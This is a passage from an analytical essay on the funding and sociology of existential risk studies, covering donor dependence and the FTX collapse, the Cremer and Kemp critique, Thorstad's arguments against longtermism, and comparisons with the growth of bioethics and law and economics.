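Grants also affect jobs, because an institute with three years of funding has a reason to offer three-year contracts, and researchers near the end of a contract have to think about what the next donor will want. The same funder may pay for several stages of one career. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, and a 2025 entry in its grants database records $2.34 million for ERA's AI fellowships. It also funds organisations that hire the people these programmes train. A young researcher who believes that Open Philanthropy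 dislikes their work has few other places to look for funding or a job.

People also move between the funder and its grantees. Coefficient Giving reports that several of its senior AI strategists left in 2025, and that it can sometimes support such work at other organisations. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife joined the staff of MATS. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and Berger was right to disclose this one. He also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

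### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided the hardest test of the field's dependence on a few donors. In February 2022 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million, much of it to work on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It also gave about a hundred people outside the fund their own budgets for making grants.

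In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Organisations that had hired people because they had been promised a grant had to find other money or let them go. Grants already received were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover recent gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX that year. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse, which saved some projects. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments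 to longtermist work while it decided how much to raise its funding standards.

The hundred outside grantmakers did not reduce the danger, because they were all spending the same donor's money. If each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, an institute with one donor has a 10% chance of losing everything that year. With five equal donors, its expected loss is still 10% of its income, but if the donors act independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

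The field's donors are not independent in this sense. Meta, which owns Facebook, lost more than half its market value in the year FTX failed, so the field's two largest sources of money shrank together. Five donors who all own technology shares and cryptocurrency give much less protection than the calculation suggests.

A conventional foundation can also create a funding gap by withdrawing from a field. The MacArthur Foundation, long a leading private funder of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding it.

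FTX's collapse showed that many of the field's jobs were fragile. It is much weaker evidence that funders controlled researchers' ideas, since people lost their grants whatever they had concluded. Relying on one donor could still make a researcher more cautious about criticising that donor, which was one of the fears Cremer and Kemp had raised eleven months before the collapse.

### What Cremer and Kemp objected to

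In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre, released *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential risk studies. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which counts every additional happy life as a gain) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future). They called this approach an ideal type, meaning that a given author may accept only parts of it.

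Their best example comes from Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, under which humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. By this definition, people who lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without inventing much would have suffered an existential catastrophe, in the same general category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would probably reject that comparison.

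Toby Ord's definition of existential risk in *The Precipice* refers to humanity's "potential" without specifying what that potential is. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then decide this in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential before knowing what it is. They accept that this matters less for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. The problem is greater for something like a ban on a technology, which one person may see as a route to safety and another as a permanent loss.

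They counted citations to show that the approach dominates. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 between them, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, and one of Bostrom's papers was published 16 years before the alternative. But Jehn and colleagues later found the same few texts at the centre of the literature.

#### Methods

Many of the objections concern method and don't depend on any view of utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp say that the field's best-known books focus on single hazards that could kill everyone and neglect how disasters combine. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a proposed response to global warming, might look safe enough on its own. But if a nuclear war or solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return quickly, while the world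 was already dealing with another catastrophe.

They think that looking for single hazards that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers. Researchers can tell a complete story about how an imagined AI system kills everyone because little evidence constrains it, whereas climate scientists have data that rule out many such stories. They would ask how much each process raises the overall chance of extinction and by what plausible route.

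They also distrust expected-value calculations that multiply an enormous benefit by a tiny probability. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, then cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth

10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives.

This is far more than the eight billion people alive today, so almost any project with a minute chance of helping could outrank saving them all. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the field ignore risks below a threshold of plausibility. This would rule out the absurd cases, but someone would have to set the threshold.

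Other objections concern what governments might do with the field's advice. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which an individual could easily build a weapon of mass destruction, and discussed making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp worry that an autocrat could use such an argument, and point out that the threat of nuclear war already helped to justify giving the American president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They ask why the field rarely considers stopping a dangerous technology. A 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon seems to have curtailed research on it.

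The complaint about bans was fairer in 2021 than it is now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the director's post at Cambridge, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By 2026 even employees of AI companies were asking for ways to slow development.

#### Proposed reforms

Cremer and Kemp recommend studying four subjects separately: the causes of global catastrophes, the causes of extinction, the ethics of extinction, and what kinds of society are desirable. They want scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions and borrow methods from climate science and disaster research. They also want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and panels of ordinary citizens to discuss its policy recommendations before governments act on them.

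Separating the subjects is the most useful of these proposals, because an epidemiologist could then work on extinction risk without first taking a view on space colonies. Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy is less complete, because most of the people a long-term policy affects have not been born and cannot join a citizens' panel. They also argue that the techno-utopian view is unpopular, noting that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that unpopularity does not make the view false, but it is a reason not to base policy for everyone on that view alone.

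### How colleagues and funders responded

In a forum post accompanying *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing the paper as emotionally draining. She and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers, including effective altruists, gave careful and useful comments, but others accused the pair of bad intentions. According to Cremer, some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether this fear was justified, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

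The funders' public replies to the critics were friendly. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the critics had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism. Another grantmaker said the paper would not count against them or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone who had said funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also expressed interest in funding critiques.

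These replies are good evidence of what the funders were willing to promise in public. But people can stay silent out of fear even when the fear is mistaken, and a junior researcher cannot easily test such a promise without risking their career. Cremer reported that some people had thanked the pair privately and asked not to be named. One anonymous commenter in the discussion expected that disagreeing openly would destroy any chance of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations.

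Some colleagues thought the paper's problem was its quality. Rubi, a commenter, objected that it covered too many subjects and skipped obvious counterarguments, especially the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answered that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, and that they were mostly listing open questions. They also complained that reviewers had held their paper to a higher standard than the field's orthodox papers. Rubi's point about counterarguments still seems right to me, since the paper often calls something "unclear" when its opponents have at least tried to explain it.

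This exchange shows why funders cannot settle the dispute by promising to judge only quality. A grantmaker who disagrees with a paper will often sincerely think it is badly argued. Having more funders would help, because one rejection may reflect only one person's taste, but work that five independent donors reject is probably weak.

Cremer's post also asked for larger changes in effective altruism, including protection for whistle-blowers, open records of funding decisions, less power for big donors and more control from below. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), published after FTX's collapse, Cremer again described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". Reducing donors' power is difficult because the big donors are private foundations, which nobody in the movement has the power to break up. A reply to Cremer, listed by the podcast Critiques of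 EA (2023), makes this point in its title, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". A donor could, however, protect whistle-blowers and publish its funding decisions while keeping control of the money.

Two months after offering to fund critics, MacAskill became an adviser to the FTX Future Fund. He resigned with the rest of its team when the FTX exchange failed.

### Seven questions from inside the field

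In June 2022 Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard, all of the Cambridge centre, raised many of the same issues more gently. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) asks:

1. How can scholars choose which risks to put first?
2. Why should extreme technological risks come before other global problems, and what harm might the field do?
3. What are the possible ways to study and manage these risks?
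4. How can the field be a coherent science?
5. How should it try to influence the world?
6. How diverse is it, and how would more diversity help?
7. How can it reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as it grows?

Jehn and colleagues, including Sundaram and Kemp, describe the 2022 paper's seven questions as issues the field must resolve to reach its potential. The 2022 paper gives no definitive answers. None of the questions is directly about who funds the field, which is surprising because money affects the answers to most of them. For example, a centre that depends on a donor for its director's salary can hardly ignore that donor's priorities when setting its own.

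In May 2023 FHI and the Cambridge centre held a joint workshop on pluralism. Participants from various institutions then issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which supports a greater variety of methods and perspectives and admits that the field has not yet achieved it. By then Cremer and Kemp's diagnosis had gained enough acceptance that other researchers were willing to sign a mild version of it.

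### Do donors dictate conclusions?

*How democratic is effective altruism really* makes the sharper charge that the movement welcomes criticism only if it doesn't challenge its funding or ideology. David Thorstad's work is a good test of the claim about ideology. While at the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad argued against one of longtermism's main arguments in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023 and in *Ethics* in 2024.

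Open Philanthropy kept renewing its support for the institute that employed Thorstad, which suggests that donors did not punish such work. The institute closed in 2025, but no public evidence connects the closure with anything Thorstad wrote.

Cremer and Kemp's later history supports the same conclusion. In 2024 an anthology edited by people in the field reprinted *Democratising Risk* as its second chapter. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2025 count of the literature, which Kemp co-wrote and which cites *Democratising Risk* approvingly on the field's lack of diversity.

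The strong claim that donors decide what researchers may conclude looks false for at least these cases, but these cases do not rule out a weaker form of pressure. Thorstad had a conventional record in philosophy and could find work elsewhere, as he did at Vanderbilt University. He also criticised longtermism on its own terms, using expected values and probabilities, and did not ask donors to give up power. An independent researcher who lives on one-year grants has more to lose. We also cannot count the papers that people decided not to write.

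### Does recruitment select for agreement?

The evidence for this claim is stronger, and the claim doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. Suppose that 30% of capable young researchers are longtermists, and that longtermists are four times as likely as others to hear about a fellowship and apply. The ratio of longtermists to others among applicants will be 30 × 4 to 70 × 1, so about 63% of applicants will be longtermists. Even a fair selection committee would then choose a mostly longtermist group.

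The numbers are invented, but the field does recruit through networks of this kind, as ERA's and MATS's applicants show. Donors deliberately fund some of those networks. The Coefficient Giving fund that supports academic research on catastrophic risks also supports "projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement" and other networks that direct people towards such risks. This is a reasonable way to find motivated people quickly, but it means that the same funder pays for research on whether these risks deserve priority and for a movement in which many members already think they do.

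Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how closely the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This was an impression from about 20 people, half of them picked as likely sceptics, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Reviewers close to effective altruism may also have been more hostile because they knew the arguments best and were therefore most likely to notice when a critic had left one out.

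### Are the founding assumptions wrong?

A generous donor or a one-sided hiring process cannot make an argument false, so Thorstad's papers, which examine the argument itself, are more useful here.

Suppose each century humanity survives is worth one unit, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk without changing the risk in later centuries would raise that value to 1/r. The gain is 1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1, whatever the value of r.

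| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | With this century made safe | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

In the first two rows, making this century perfectly safe is worth one century of human life. That is a very large benefit, but far smaller than the astronomical figures in Bostrom's papers. Thorstad showed that high risk in every century weakens the case for longtermism, because even if this century were safe, humanity would probably die out soon afterwards. People often assume that greater danger strengthens the case.

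The third row shows what longtermists need: a dangerous present followed by a very safe future. Many of them believe this, perhaps because they expect settlements on other planets or a well-designed AI to protect us. Thorstad thinks they have not given good enough reasons to expect risk to fall so far. For example, when Beckstead estimated the length of humanity's future, he assumed at least a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, or ten million centuries. At a constant risk, that requires a chance of extinction below about 1 in 2 million per century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, so anyone who accepts both figures must expect the danger to fall by a factor of more than 300,000.

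The simple model favors Thorstad's argument in one way, because it assumes every century is equally valuable. The gain is larger if people spread through space and later centuries have far larger populations.

The same calculation applies to an older dispute with Émile Torres, who has accused longtermists of being ready to sacrifice living people for tiny changes in probability. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* replies that the probabilities are not tiny because, using Ord's figure, good policies might cut existential risk by between 1% and 10%. This is a good answer to that charge, but the longtermist argument still depends on the future being safe. If later centuries are just as dangerous as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only a tenth of a century.

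Ten years of life for all humanity would be an excellent return on a few billion dollars, and preventing extinction would also save everybody alive at the time. Jehn and colleagues read a 2023 paper by Thorstad as finding that prevention is probably cost-effective, given how little humanity spends on it. His criticism therefore most weakens the claim that existential risk must take priority over almost everything else, and there is still a case for studying it.

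#### The argument from origins

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attack the assumptions by tracing where they came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism" (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). Extropianism and cosmism are forms of technological optimism about overcoming human limits and expanding into space. Singularitarians expect machines more intelligent than people to transform the world.

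In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace this bundle of ideas to the British and American eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that the bundle motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that discriminatory attitudes survive within it. In their view, talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do now. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

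The historical links are real, and Bostrom's 1996 email made it harder to dismiss the worry that the old attitudes survive. But an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true, and the label covers people who want opposite things, including some of the people most worried about extinction, who are trying to stop the race for general AI. Globaia's summary of the article also cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

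In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies some assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that it treats a diverse set of people as one dangerous movement. Many longtermists refuse to follow strange thought experiments to their conclusions. Brennan adds that caring about the far future can make present problems such as climate change more important.

Gebru and Torres identify a reason to examine the field's ideas about which lives are most valuable, particularly its ideas about enhanced or posthuman lives, but most work on existential risk doesn't depend on those ideas. A researcher can study how to feed people after a volcanic eruption, or how a government would detect a new pandemic, without deciding whether a posthuman life is worth more than ours.

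## How bioethics and law and economics became established

Private donors also paid for much of the early growth of bioethics and of law and economics, which universities now treat as ordinary fields. Bioethics studies moral questions in medicine and biology. Law and economics uses economic theory to explain legal rules or suggest better ones. Around 1960 neither had much of a place in American universities. By 1990 most medical schools taught some ethics, and many leading law schools had programmes in law and economics.

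Muehlhauser (2017) studied both fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy because it wanted lessons for its own funding of research on the risks from advanced AI. He looked most closely at bioethics and spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, to which law and economics partly belongs. His main finding was that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and that these often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in who paid for them and in how much outside events helped.

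| Field | Main sources of money | What else helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bioethics | Foundations and a federal humanities agency | Medical scandals, new technology, court cases |
| Law and economics | Conservative foundations | Many easy, unanswered research questions |
| Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market ideas | Big companies and wealthy individuals | The economic crises of the 1970s |
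| American geriatrics | Largely one foundation, which had given $451 million by 2012 | An ageing population |
| American environmentalism | Members and small donors, with early help from foundations | A surge of public concern in the late 1960s |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Influential books and undercover investigations |

Muehlhauser also covered cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which stayed small. Bioethics and law and economics are the most useful comparisons for existential risk studies, because both had to gain acceptance in universities and began with a few centres and donors.

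### Bioethics

American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. But in a 2013 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the philosopher Robert Baker argues that from 1903 until the 1970s their main professional body, the American Medical Association, left each doctor to interpret its principles alone. It therefore had little to offer when new machines raised questions that no doctor could settle privately. Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, gives two examples. Hospitals had to choose which patients would get scarce dialysis machines, and ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working.

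Scandals made the gap harder to ignore. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left about 400 poor black men with syphilis untreated and uninformed so it could watch the disease progress.

European doctors had the same machines but kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Bioethicists in both countries had less influence than their American counterparts. This comparison is the best evidence for Baker's theory, because technology alone cannot explain why the new field took hold first in the United States. It isn't conclusive, since the United States also had richer foundations and took more disputes to court.

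Daniel Callahan, a young philosopher writing a book on abortion, found that he needed law, medicine and social science as well as philosophy. No university department covered them all. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Bioethics Centers*, Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin therefore founded the Hastings Center in 1969 as an independent institute near New York. The Rockefeller Foundation gave much of the early money. The center hired full-time researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal.

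The center's staff had little job security. In Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019*, a former colleague remembers Callahan occasionally warning that the money might run out within months. The staff often talked over coffee about what they would do if the center closed, because there were few other jobs in bioethics.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 inside Georgetown University, with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. It set up professorships and ran a degree with the philosophy department. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It also built a large research library and edited an encyclopaedia of bioethics. Almost all later bioethics centres were also in universities.

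The government soon needed people who knew the subject. In 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that Albert Jonsen, in *Remembering Ted Kennedy*, counts among the origins of bioethics. Jonsen then served on the national commission that Congress set up to protect people who take part in research. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the commission's best-known document, the Belmont Report of 1978.

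A year later Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They argued that doctors should respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and act justly. Medical schools had not required ethics courses, so publishers had seen no market for textbooks and the book had no established rival. When the schools began to teach ethics, they used what was available, and a generation of doctors learned the bioethicists' vocabulary.

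Doctors resented the newcomers but had reasons to put up with them. Mohr explains that the bioethicists' answers let medicine carry on without damaging internal disputes. With a definition of brain death, for instance, a hospital knew when it could switch off a ventilator, and recognised guidelines gave it some legal protection.

Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the funders did mostly obvious things and "got lucky" in how much they achieved.

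### How quickly bioethics spread

Baker reports two statistics that overstate the rise of bioethics. The first is that no medical school in a 1972 survey required an ethics course and that 84% required one by 1984. The second is that the share of hospitals with an ethics committee, which advises on difficult cases, rose from 4.3% to 60% in about two years.

The 84% figure seems to come from a study published in 1985. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Bioethics Education*, that study found that 84% of schools taught "human values" in some form in the first two years, which is a much looser standard than requiring an ethics course. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) describes the result the same way.

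| Year | What American medical schools reported |
| --- | --- |
| 1972 | None of 94 required a medical ethics course |
| 1974 | 97 of 107 taught some medical ethics, but only 6 required it |
| 1985 | 84% taught "human values" in the first two years |
| 1989 | 43 of 127 had a separate required ethics course |
| 2000 | 46 of 125 had a separate required course, and 104 taught ethics within another required course |
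| 2022 | 54 of 61 had a mandatory introductory course |

By 1989, therefore, only about a third of schools required a separate ethics course, and that share barely grew over the next decade. Most schools taught ethics within existing courses. The 2022 figure, from *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools*, may be too high because only 39% of schools replied and those with a course had more reason to answer.

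The hospital figures come from two different surveys. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, reports that a presidential commission surveyed 602 hospitals in 1982 and found committees in 3% of them. All the hospitals with committees had more than 200 beds, and Baker's 4.3% is probably the share among hospitals of that size. The 60% comes from a survey by the American Hospital Association, which had found 26% two years earlier. So committees became a little more than twice as common between 1983 and 1985, which is still very fast.

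Much of that growth came from outside pressure. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on whether the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious patient, could have her ventilator withdrawn. It said that families should make such decisions in consultation with an ethics committee, which the judges wrongly believed hospitals commonly had. In the early 1980s the federal government tried to police the treatment of severely disabled newborns, and medical associations replied that local committees would do it better. Even the American Medical Association, which according to Baker had opposed ethics committees, called for voluntary ones in 1984.

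In 1987 Maryland went further and passed a law requiring hospitals to have ethics committees. Two years later, 55 of 63 Maryland hospitals surveyed had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia, where many administrators saw no need for one. But 14 of 18 hospitals in Washington, DC, had a committee without such a law, so the law was not the only influence. From 1992 the main hospital accreditor required a committee or something similar, and hospitals without accreditation risked losing federal Medicare payments. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) found ethics programmes in 97% of the 372 hospitals that answered its survey.

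Scholars had supplied the ideas of bioethics, but courts, legislators and accreditors brought them into hospitals whose managers had never asked for them. Medical schools came under similar pressure in 1985, when their accreditor began to require teaching on ethical subjects.

### Law and economics

The University of Chicago's law school had employed scholars with an interest in economics since the 1930s. Ronald Coase and Richard Posner, both associated with Chicago, wrote two of the main texts in law and economics, Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" and Posner's 1973 book *Economic Analysis of Law*.

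Early recruits found the work easy. Douglas Baird, later dean of the Chicago law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. If a court makes a creditor wait three years for $100 and the interest rate is 5%, the claim is worth only about $86 today, even if the debt is eventually paid in full. Economists already knew this, but a young law professor could build a career by working out what it meant for one legal rule after another.

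Henry Manne, a law professor, turned these ideas into a movement. He ran summer seminars at the University of Rochester that taught law professors enough economics to use in their research. He turned down a job at Yale in 1973 and went to Miami, where he could start a Law and Economics Center and run it as he liked. He later became dean at George Mason University and built its law school's curriculum around law and economics. He also arranged fellowships, paid for by the conservative John M. Olin Foundation, for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 Olin fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools.

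Manne's best-known programme gave federal judges a free trip to a Florida resort if they took two weeks of economics classes. By 1990, according to Muehlhauser, 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. This figure and most of the story come from *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of “Law and Economics”* (Mayeux 2014) quotes Teles as writing that the institute "hosted 40 percent of the federal judiciary" at its height in 1990, which seems to mean attendance in that year alone. Muehlhauser's reading is more plausible, because a resort seminar could hardly have held several hundred judges at once.

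Teles thinks the judges' presence mattered at least as much as what they learned. If judges took the ideas seriously, other lawyers could no longer dismiss those ideas as "crazy and irresponsible". Eminent supporters gave existential risk studies the same kind of credibility, but Manne's judges also took two weeks of lessons.

To test the effect of the seminars, researchers later used freedom-of-information requests to find out which judges had attended, and then analysed the judges' decisions (Farrell 2018, *Law and Economics*). Some of the researchers write in *As if the last 30 years never happened* (LPE Project) that attendance affected how judges decided cases, even after adjusting for the factors that predict who would attend. Hardly any other field-building programme has been tested this way. However, the study measures influence on the courts and gives no direct evidence that the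 seminars helped the field gain acceptance in universities.

The Olin Foundation had learned about law and economics from Manne, and in the early 1980s it began to pay for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes opened at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, or more than $9 million in 2017 prices. Some of the spread was imitation, but Olin was also paying the imitators, so it is hard to say how many schools would have started programmes at their own expense.

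The donors did not get quite the field they had wanted. According to a summary of Teles on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, moderate liberals came to dominate the subject as it entered the mainstream, and it became more mathematical and less useful to people who were not economists. A field that recruits from established disciplines will probably take on their opinions. This might reassure critics who worry about donors' influence on existential risk studies, but law and economics needed many members and university posts before it diverged from what its donors wanted.

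### Existential risk studies compared

Bioethics and law and economics both acquired centres, teaching material, trained people and outside demand.

| | Bioethics | Law and economics | Existential risk studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early centre | Hastings, 1969 | Miami, soon after 1973 | Oxford, 2005 |
| Textbook | 1979 | 1973 | 2023 |
| Trained people | 55 graduate students at Georgetown within three years | 33 Olin fellows, 16 of them in academic posts | Short fellowships, and about 30 students in Cambridge's first master's class |
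| Outside demand | Hospitals, medical schools, courts, Congress | Law schools and judges | Companies and governments for AI, but little for other risks |

Bioethics and law and economics did not develop in the same order. In law and economics, Posner's *Economic Analysis of Law* came out before Manne opened the Miami center. In bioethics, the Senate was holding hearings six years before Beauchamp and Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Neither field finished one step before starting the next, so neither is a precedent for a funder who insists on working that way.

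Existential risk studies has done best at setting up centres. It has also been well funded compared with law and economics. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant to FHI in 2018 was larger than everything conservative foundations are known to have given to law and economics in the late 1980s, even after adjusting for inflation. But FHI depended on a single faculty, whereas the Olin Foundation spread its money over many law schools, so no single dean could have ended the programme.

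Existential risk studies took 18 years from the founding of its first centre to produce an influential textbook, compared with ten years for bioethics. The delay matters less than whether readers can apply what the textbook teaches. A doctor who has read Beauchamp and Childress can apply the four principles to a patient's case, and a lawyer who has read Posner can ask what incentives a rule creates. Existential risk studies has no method that its researchers use as widely.

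The Olin fellowships suggest a way to train people that existential risk studies has hardly tried. They helped economists earn law degrees so that law schools could hire them as ordinary professors. Cambridge's new doctorate in global risk doesn't offer this route into an established department. A programme closer to Olin's would pay someone who already knows the field to take a doctorate in epidemiology or crop science. The Global Priorities Institute did something similar for young economists before it closed.

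A new type of degree can still work once employers want it. The first bioethicists came from philosophy, theology, law and medicine. By 2003, there were more than 60 master's programmes in bioethics, and hospitals and medical schools had been hiring bioethicists for years. *Bioethics Centers* expected future scholars to need a qualification in the field.

Existential risk studies lags furthest behind bioethics and law and economics in demand for its specialists. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, draws on Teles to argue that lasting legal change needs a supply of trained people as well as a demand for reform. For most existential risks, demand is the scarcer of the two. The field could train more specialists in volcanic winters, but no hospital, court or accreditor has to employ one.

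AI is the exception. As in Baker's account of bioethics, outsiders took up a subject that the profession had neglected. But many computer scientists then began working on AI safety themselves, and philosophers never gained the authority over it that bioethicists have over medical ethics.

### How much the two successes prove

Muehlhauser picked cases that resembled the young field of AI risk and had good written histories. He found some of them in collections of philanthropic successes. Failed fields seldom attract historians, so a search like this will turn up too many successes. Suppose 100 new fields all set up centres and fellowships, and 20 of them become established. A researcher who studied ten of the successes and two of the failures would find that the methods worked in 83% of cases, when the true rate was 20%.

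The conservative legal movement offers a partial check, because its donors also paid for failures. They spent millions of dollars on regional law firms meant to fight liberal causes in court. According to Teles, the firms stayed close to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government help suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised almost the whole effort in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He advised donors to organise the work by issue, depend less on business and compete for ideas in the universities. Several foundations moved their money, and the firms founded later won important cases before the Supreme Court.

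Money was therefore not enough, even with the same donors and the same cause. The donors also acted on Horowitz's harsh criticism, though he had an easier task than Cremer and Kemp because he told donors how to win and did not question their right to decide.

Nobody knows what would have happened to bioethics or law and economics without the grants. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly, but says it is hard to be sure. Teles doubts that anyone else would have built what Manne built. Other historians give more weight to events that no donor controlled, and Mayeux compares two of their accounts with Teles's. Daniel Rodgers connects the rise of law and economics with a general enthusiasm for markets after the turmoil of the 1970s. Brad Snyder describes a generation of young law professors rebelling against their teachers' theory of how judges should decide cases. Mayeux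 suggests that all three accounts may be right: the rebels wanted a new theory, the enthusiasm for markets led them to economics, and Manne's seminars brought in people who would never have looked for it.

Historians of bioethics disagree in much the same way. In his more recent book, Baker gives much of the credit to whistleblowers such as Peter Buxtun, who helped expose the Tuskegee study. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, suggests that some readers will put more weight on changes in American health care and on the Hastings and Kennedy centres. If Baker is right, the centres depended on scandals that others uncovered.

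Both fields also had existing professions to serve. The United States had more than 100 medical schools, thousands of hospitals and a large legal profession, and the people in them made decisions every day that the new scholars could help with. A patient's family would soon notice bad advice from an ethics committee, whereas a government that takes advice on preventing human extinction may never find out whether it was any good.

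Funders can sometimes create demand deliberately. The John A. Hartford Foundation, which paid for much of the growth of American geriatrics, worked with its grantees to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams. Medical schools then had a reason to teach the subject. Researchers who study food supply after a catastrophe could press governments to include the loss of a year's harvest in national emergency plans. Governments would then need people to write and update those plans, which would give the researchers employers who did not depend on a donor's interest in extinction.

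## Why asteroid defence was accepted and molecular nanotechnology was not

People who warned about asteroid impacts, or promised machines that would build things atom by atom, met more doubt than bioethicists, who dealt with hospitals that everyone knew existed. Most of the public knew about asteroid impacts and such machines from science fiction. NASA now has a planetary defence office, which works to protect Earth from asteroids and comets, but molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build those machines, has attracted little money or scientific attention. Cryonics, the practice of storing dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, has also attracted little of either.

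### From a layer of clay to a survey of the sky

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that a huge asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Luis Alvarez's Nobel prize helped persuade other scientists to consider the idea, but geologists could also dig up the same layer and test it. Researchers later matched the impact to a buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico.

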